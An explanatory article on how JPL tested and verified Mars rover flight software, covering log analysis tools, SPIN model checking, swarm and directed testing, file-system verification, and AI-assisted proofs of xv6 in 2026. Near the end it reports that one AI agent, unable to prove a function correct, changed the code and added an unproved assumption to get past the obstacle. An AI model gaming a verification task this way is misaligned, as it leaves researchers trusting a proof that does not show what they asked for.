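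The infrastructure team next built a registry of expected and forbidden events. A script could register what should follow a command and carry on, while the registry checked for reports in the background. This made tests much faster. The team expected many questions and bug reports but received hardly any. When it searched all the test scripts, it found that more than half of the registry's functions had never been used, and only three had been used more than twice. The registry had not solved the problem of order, and it made scripts hard to read by mixing commands with checks. Each engineer had quietly worked around it, probably assuming that it suited everyone else.

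One test engineer then sketched a simple list of events that should and should not follow a drill command. The laboratory turned this idea into LogScope, which checks the complete log against written patterns after a test ends. A separate program first sorts the events by the time they happened on the spacecraft. Commands come from the ground and have no spacecraft time, so the program uses the time at which the spacecraft reported dispatching them for execution.

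Barringer, Groce and colleagues (2010), in *An Entry Point for Formal Methods*, give a general pattern for commands. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```text
after COMMAND(name, number), require:
    DISPATCH(name, number)
    SUCCESS(name, number), and no second SUCCESS(name, number)
    no DISPATCH_FAILURE(name, number)
    no FAILURE(name, number)
```

Every command must be dispatched, succeed exactly once and never fail. The name and number tie each report to the right command. Consider this invented log:

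| Event | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command | `TAKE_IMAGE`, number 7 |
| 2 | Dispatch | `TAKE_IMAGE`, number 7 |
| 3 | State reading | Battery at 81% |
| 4 | Success | `TAKE_IMAGE`, number 7 |
| 5 | Data file | One image |
| 6 | Success | `TAKE_IMAGE`, number 7 |

Event 1 starts the check, event 2 is the required dispatch, and event 4 is the required success. Events 3 and 5 do not matter to this pattern. Event 6 violates it because the same command has now succeeded twice. If event 6 had carried the number 8, it would have belonged to a different command. A script that waited for a success report would have stopped at event 4 and passed the test.

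In its first trial, LogScope found an error of this kind, a previously unknown fault that made the flight software report some successes twice. The laboratory had used it to repeat an older test that sent commands in random groups of 400, but with a more thorough description of correct behaviour.

An engineer testing the rover's power module then replaced unreliable checks with a program that wrote hundreds of patterns automatically, which exposed several more faults. Engineers also adopted LogScope for the software that checks files sent from Earth and the software that fires the spacecraft's small explosive devices. JPL gave the tool a Mariner Award for improving productivity and software quality. LogScope's developers reported these successes themselves, and they did not measure how much time it saved or how many errors the engineers would have found without it.

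The log was not always reliable because some readings carried the time when the spacecraft began a round of measurements, rather than the later time when it took the reading. On rare occasions, this made a command's effect appear to come before the command. A pattern that depends on order can then give the wrong answer even when the flight software is correct.

Writing patterns was also laborious. The general pattern above covers every command but does not specify what the drill should do. The laboratory therefore added a way to learn patterns from earlier runs. An engineer chose a run that looked right and approved the resulting pattern, editing it first if necessary. LogScope then reported where later runs differed, ignoring details such as exact times, which change with every release. The version in use recorded the sequences in earlier runs but could not generalise from them. This method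 helps engineers notice changes, but it relies on their judgement, because any error they miss in the chosen run becomes part of the expected behaviour.

The laboratory did not try to generate sophisticated random tests for the complete flight software. Groce and colleagues explain that early versions were so fragile that they were hard just to run. Engineers were still struggling to understand failures in simple, expected situations, and thousands more failures in strange situations would have made that harder.

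### Havelund's later tools

Havelund continued to work on this problem and, with Howard Barringer of the University of Manchester, developed TraceContract, a library for the programming language Scala. They argue in *TRACECONTRACT* that a full programming language with added ways to describe events over time is the best choice for some kinds of log analysis. Engineers can then use ordinary code when a simple pattern is not enough. The library can also run code in response to a violation, according to NASA's description, *TraceContract*.

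*Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, by Barringer, Havelund and colleagues, applies TRACECONTRACT to the rules that missions write to avoid failures during operations. Missions usually keep these rules in tables, and people may have to check them by hand. Havelund, at JPL, later co-wrote a paper on a flight rule checker for LADEE, a NASA probe that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014.

A failure on Curiosity gave another reason for better checks. Nearly two years after landing, the rover lost three days of science because its file system took too long to become ready and a step in setting up radio communication did not happen on time. Havelund (2017), in *Formal Methods Efforts at JPL*, gives this as an example of interactions that engineers should ideally find before launch but cannot easily list in advance. Comparing the file system's outputs with those of a second implementation would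 not have helped, because the outputs could be correct and still come too late.

The communication software had about 50 states. Mars 2020 and Europa Clipper, a probe to Jupiter's moon Europa, were also to use it. Havelund and Joshi modelled it in Scala, with monitors that checked its behaviour during each test. They also planned to generate the test cases automatically.

Havelund was also working on two other ways to analyse logs. One, nfer, condenses long streams of events into a few meaningful intervals. For example, one rule can combine the start and end of a restart into an interval, and a second can combine two restarts close together into a double restart. A third can report a risk if the spacecraft was sending data to Earth during the double restart. This helps engineers understand a log before they know what correct behaviour is.

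The other tool checks rules that apply to any number of people, files or other items. In one of Havelund's examples, a user may access a file only while logged in and while the file is open. John logs in, opens a file, reads it, closes it and then tries to read it again, and the monitor reports the second read as a violation. To do this for many users and files, the monitor has to record the set of logged-in users and the set of open files. It gives each item a binary number and stores each set as a network of yes-or-no decisions about the digits, which can take far less space than a list.

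*A Python Library for Trace Analysis* (Dams, Havelund and Kauffman, 2022) describes PyContract. Users write their checks directly in Python, which was also the language of Curiosity's test scripts, rather than in a separate language like LogScope's. Dams and colleagues report that a project used PyContract to analyse logs from Europa Clipper, but they do not say in their summary whether it found any errors.

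By 2024 Havelund was applying monitors to machines that make more of their own decisions. Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomica*, describe a JPL project that combines monitors with several ways of choosing tests, including random testing and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring it closer to a goal. The system can look for situations that make a rover fail, or for ranges of conditions in which it does not. The team tried it on a prototype of the rover for the proposed Endurance mission, using a monitor to check whether each drive finished or ended in an emergency stop. The project led to bug fixes in two JPL tools, including Havelund's monitoring tool Daut, but the team did not report how many faults it found in the rover's software.

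Havelund has since worked on AI systems outside spaceflight. The Runtime Verification 2026 programme lists a talk he co-wrote with Cohen, Omer and Peled on using rules like the one in the file-access example to monitor conversations with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

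## Model checking and the limits of proof

Curiosity's flight software ran 120 tasks in parallel. Race conditions between such tasks had caused many failures on earlier missions, and ordinary tests often miss them because each test tries only one order of the tasks' steps. This is why JPL's tests had missed the deadlock in Remote Agent.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Two tasks of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and two tasks of ten steps each in 184,756. If 120 tasks take one step each, there are more than 10^198 orders.

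SPIN searches states instead of orders, which saves a lot of work because many orders lead to the same state. A state consists of the value of every variable and the point each task has reached. SPIN runs the next step of one task and stores the resulting state. It repeats this until no task can move or it reaches a state it has already stored. It then goes back to the last point where it could have run a different task and tries that one. However, 120 independent one-step tasks still have about 10^36 states, too many for any computer to search. The laboratory therefore checked critical parts of Curiosity's software separately.

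The simplest properties SPIN can check are that no assertion fails and that the tasks never deadlock. It can also check statements about time, such as that an answer eventually follows every request. If a property fails, SPIN lists the steps that led to the failure.

### A queue with a flawed proof

NASA's rules prevented Holzmann from publishing flight code, so he demonstrated the method on a public algorithm for a queue that several tasks can use at once without locking it. Its designers had published it in 2000 with a four-page summary of a correctness proof. A few years later, a master's thesis project tried to reproduce the proof in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of an argument, and found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. Each proof attempt reportedly took several months. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later showed that a model checker could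 find the flaws in less than two days, most of it spent writing the model by hand.

Holzmann's test uses two tasks, simplified here:

```c
/* writer */
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    while (pushRight(i) != OKAY) { }

/* reader */
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    while ((v = popRight()) == EMPTY) { }
    assert(v == i);
}
```

The writer adds the numbers 0 to 9, and the reader checks that they arrive in that order. SPIN reported this failure:

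1. The writer begins to add 0. It creates an item, sees that the queue is empty and stalls just before the instruction that would attach the item to the queue.
2. The reader asks for a value and receives 0, although the writer has not finished adding it.
3. The reader now expects 1. It asks again and receives 0 a second time, so the assertion fails.

A tool called Modex automatically turned the C code into a model. The whole check took about 12 seconds, of which the search took 0.02 seconds.

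The demonstration's assertion can fail even when the queue works correctly. Both routines work on the right-hand end of the queue, so the last value added should come out first. If the writer adds 0 and 1 before the reader removes anything, a correct queue returns 1 and the assertion fails. The published steps also don't match the published code. The writer's check finds the queue empty, but the reader's identical check finds that it isn't, although nothing has changed the queue in between. The earlier work leaves no doubt that the algorithm was wrong, but Holzmann's example is better evidence of how little effort the tools require than of what was wrong with this queue.

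### What SPIN checked on Curiosity

The laboratory used Modex and SPIN on critical parallel algorithms in Curiosity's C code. It analysed the flash file system, the data-management software and the program that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up.

Engineers still wrote the models for larger parts by hand. The largest part was a data-management module of about 45,000 lines, which they reduced to a model of about 1,600 lines with help from the module's designer. As with Remote Agent, finding no errors in such a small model would have been weak evidence that the software itself had none.

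Holzmann reported that most of these searches found subtle errors between parallel tasks, and that the team fixed several weaknesses before launch. He did not say how many errors there were or how serious. The team repeated the file system search after every change to the code, and it often caught new mistakes with surprising ease.

### Running the real code

Holzmann and Joshi also developed model-driven verification, in which SPIN runs the actual C program. An engineer writes a test program in SPIN's modelling language, listing the operations and inputs that SPIN may choose. The engineer also specifies where in memory the C program keeps its data, so that SPIN can save that memory, run an operation, then restore the memory and try a different operation from the same point. SPIN can therefore try every listed operation in a rare situation, where a random tester would try one and move on.

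The method depends on restoring everything, because if the engineer forgets one variable, the program continues with a mixture of old and new data. Groce and colleagues describe tools that automatically add checks for such mistakes to the C code. These tools made the method so much easier that the group stopped writing separate random testers. Groce and Joshi (2008) report in *Random Testing and Model Checking* that the test program for Curiosity's flash file system had about 2,700 lines, roughly half as many as the earlier random tester. The file system itself had about 8,000 lines.

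The group could not search all the file system's states, even with a tiny simulated flash memory. Week-long searches on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory indicated that there were at least trillions of states, although the group had told SPIN to ignore many differences between them.

Abstraction means ignoring differences between states. One of the group's abstractions recorded only whether each block was free, in use or dead, and how many of its pages held current or outdated data. The abstraction is sound if, whenever two states have the same summary, every state one step from either of them has the same summary as some state one step from the other. It then doesn't matter which of the two states SPIN explores.

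The file system did not meet this condition, because its next step could also depend on the order of the pages and on what the outdated ones contained. SPIN might therefore explore one state, skip another with the same summary, and miss an error reachable only from the skipped state. The group accepted this risk because it was looking for errors and had given up on proving there were none.

### Many short searches

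A long systematic search can also get stuck in one region. Groce and Joshi built a small example in which an error depends on an early choice between two options, followed by several choices among about 1,000 numbers. SPIN tries every number for the last choice before it reconsiders an earlier one. It made more than 10.6 million choices before finding the error, while a mostly random search needed 13.

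The laboratory's solution, swarm verification, replaces one long search with many short ones that try the options in different orders and go to different depths. The searches don't need to communicate, so they can run on as many processors as are available. They often took seconds to find an error that a single search had taken hours to find. Groce and colleagues found that ten minutes of swarm search on six processor cores, one hour of computing in total, covered more than twice as many paths through the code as a single 12-hour search.

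### Comparing the methods

Groce and Joshi wrote a test program that could run as either a model checker or a random tester, with the same operations and inputs. They ran each method on Curiosity's file system for between 5 minutes and 3 hours.

Random testing eventually matched model checking on the code that receives requests from other programs. On the code that manages the flash memory, model checking did better at almost every time limit and executed about 86% of the statements. Random testing reached more distinct block summaries until about 50 minutes, when model checking overtook it.

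Model checking and random testing differed most in how many combinations of page types in the flash memory they covered. Groce and colleagues report that model checking reached every combination known to be reachable, while random testing never reached more than 65% of them. They could not prove that no other combinations were reachable, but any others would have broken a rule of the file system's design.

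The comparison probably favours model checking. The group had designed the test program for model checking and kept the choice of inputs small. The random tester also lacked the list of earlier file paths that had made the laboratory's first random tester effective. When Groce and Joshi allowed reads and writes of more than 300 different sizes instead of 5, random testing did slightly better on some files, although it still tended to fall behind over time. They measured how much of the program each method reached, which is only a rough guide to how many errors the method would find. Their results support using model checking for long runs on this file system, but don't show that it is better in general.

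Directed testing uses what it learns from one run to choose the inputs for the next. Suppose an error occurs only when `hash(x) == y`, where `hash` scrambles a number in a way that is hard to reverse. Random values of `x` and `y` will almost never satisfy this condition. A directed tester runs the program once with some `x`, records the result of `hash(x)`, and uses that result as `y` in the next run, with the same `x`. By changing the outcome of one such condition at a time, it can make the program follow one new path after another.

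The laboratory first used this method to generate the contents of a 504-byte flash memory. In 13 days the tool, Splat, produced 79,548 versions, and the file software rejected every one as invalid. The group then started with a valid, empty memory and used Splat to generate the inputs for three writes and a read. Splat quickly found the arithmetic overflow that random testing and model checking had missed. After the repair, it covered all the remaining paths within an hour and found nothing else. Each test required heavy computation, so Groce and colleagues suggest using Splat to fill gaps after the faster methods have covered most of the program.

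None of these methods helps if the test program is wrong, as the laboratory had found with Curiosity's file system. Besides counting paths, Groce and colleagues suggest planting simple errors in the file system to see whether the tests catch them.

### Where other tools failed

The group had hoped to verify some critical parts completely. It chose an easy first target, a 50-line function that removes unnecessary slashes and dots from file paths. BLAST and MAGIC, two model checkers that build simplified models from source code, either could not build a model or could not reach an answer. A third model checker, CBMC, turns a program into a large logical formula and looks for a solution that represents an error. It verified the function for paths of up to six characters, but was still running after 24 hours on longer ones.

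These failures surprised the group, whose members had helped develop some of the tools. The tools' authors might have been able to help, but export controls made it hard to send them flight code. SPIN did better on the same function once the group restricted the input to the special characters and one ordinary letter. This restriction is reasonable because the function treats all ordinary letters alike.

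The laboratory also tried to prove the file system's design correct with ACL2, a theorem prover that needs a lot of human guidance. After about three months the group had proved more than 230 theorems, but these established only that the function that creates a directory gives the right result if it finishes, a property called partial correctness. The hardest part was showing that directories could never form a loop. The design was not divided into layers that could be proved separately, and the group reorganised it to make later proofs easier.

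Groce and colleagues concluded that a full proof was impossible with the time and staff they had, and with requirements and hardware behaviour still changing. Even a finished proof would have covered only the design, and the group would still have had to show that the C code followed it.

### The file system challenge

In 2005 Joshi and Holzmann proposed the problem to other researchers. GC6's *The FLASH filestore Mini-Challenge* describes the task, which was to build a flash file system with 20 basic operations, such as creating, reading and renaming files, and to check by computer that it was correct. If the power failed during an operation, the file system had to restart as if the operation had either finished or never begun. It also had to cope with failing flash blocks. File permissions and links were optional. Joshi and Holzmann asked whether this was possible with existing methods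 and how much of the work computers could do.

Progress was slow at first. By December 2007, researchers had converted about half of an older description of the Unix file system into a form computers could check, and had proved the design of one data structure.

Others later got much further, and *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) lists more than half a dozen projects that verified file systems. FSCQ (2015) came with a proof that it survives crashes, but handled only one operation at a time. DaisyNFS (2022) added parallel operations. Cogent and Flashix dealt with flash memory, which makes them the closest to what Joshi and Holzmann had asked for. These projects show that verifying a practical file system is possible, but most proofs of file systems assume a simplified model of the disk and leave out the driver that controls the real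 one.

They also don't help with the file systems that people already use. Su, Liu and colleagues worked on that problem with Holzmann, who was by then at Nimble Research, in *Model-Checking Support for File System Development* (2021). Like JPL, they had trouble returning Linux file systems to earlier states. Restoring only the disk left newer information in Linux's memory, which corrupted the file system. Disconnecting and reconnecting the file system after every operation solved this, but it was slow and could hide errors in the data held in memory. They therefore wrote a file system that could save and restore its own state.

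*Metis* (Liu, Adkar and colleagues, 2024), again with Holzmann as a co-author, describes a tool that came out of this work. The tool uses SPIN to run the same operations on two file systems and compare the results. The team first used it to find and fix 11 errors in its own reference file system. The team then compared that system with Ext4, a widely used Linux file system, by running 18 copies of the tool in parallel for a month. The copies performed more than 3 billion operations and found no difference.

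With this reference, Metis found 12 potential errors in five other file systems. Developers have confirmed five, including one that had been there for 16 years, and Linux has adopted the team's fix for that one. The approach is similar to the laboratory's and has the same limit. Liu and colleagues say there are too many possible inputs and states to explore completely.

### The cost of a proof in 2026

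Before AI systems could help, proving real code correct took years. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that verifying it took 22 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) lists 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified a system of similar size in 102 days. The system, xv6, is a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code, including a file system that must survive power failures. The proof is 1.6 million lines long. AI agents running in Claude Code wrote about four-fifths of it, conversion tools generated the rest, and the proof checker Rocq checked the result. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time.

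The proof exposed ten errors in the core of xv6. Several were race conditions, the kind of error that the laboratory used SPIN to find. In one, a task that was deleting a file marked the file's record as free before it had finished using the record. If another task reused the record for a new file and then deleted that file too, the record was lost until the next restart.

Other estimates are much higher. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) puts the cost of proving seL4 with AI at $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees, assuming 70,000 to 140,000 statements to prove at an average of $12.60 each. The $12.60 average comes from another AI prover's results on benchmark problems, while the xv6 project paid a flat rate, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The xv6 result deserves more weight because the researchers completed the proof. But they were experts,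 Kaashoek had co-written xv6, and they gave the agents 6,058 instructions.

General-purpose agents seem to be enough for much of the work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code and similar tools did better than systems built specifically to write proofs. But writing proofs is still considerably harder for AI than writing code, according to *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026).

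AI also reduces the work of updating a proof when the software changes, which had been one of the laboratory's main obstacles. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times, each time for a new version of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions, but one that changed what the program was supposed to do took more than 12 hours.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to prove. One agent could not prove a function correct because the function contained an error, so it changed the code and added an unproved assumption to get around the problem. Late in the project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the work was finished, expecting it to say yes. It answered that the part on surviving crashes was not. The crash theorem was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. A long design document already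 recorded this, but the researchers had not read it in full. Rocq had accepted the proof because it checks only whether a proof establishes the stated theorem.

The finished theorem covers power failures at any moment, but it is about an ordinary disk and does not cover failing flash blocks, which Joshi and Holzmann's challenge requires a file system to handle. It also limits what xv6 may do but does not guarantee that xv6 will ever do anything. A similar theorem about Curiosity would not have ruled out the file system delay that made the rover lose science time.
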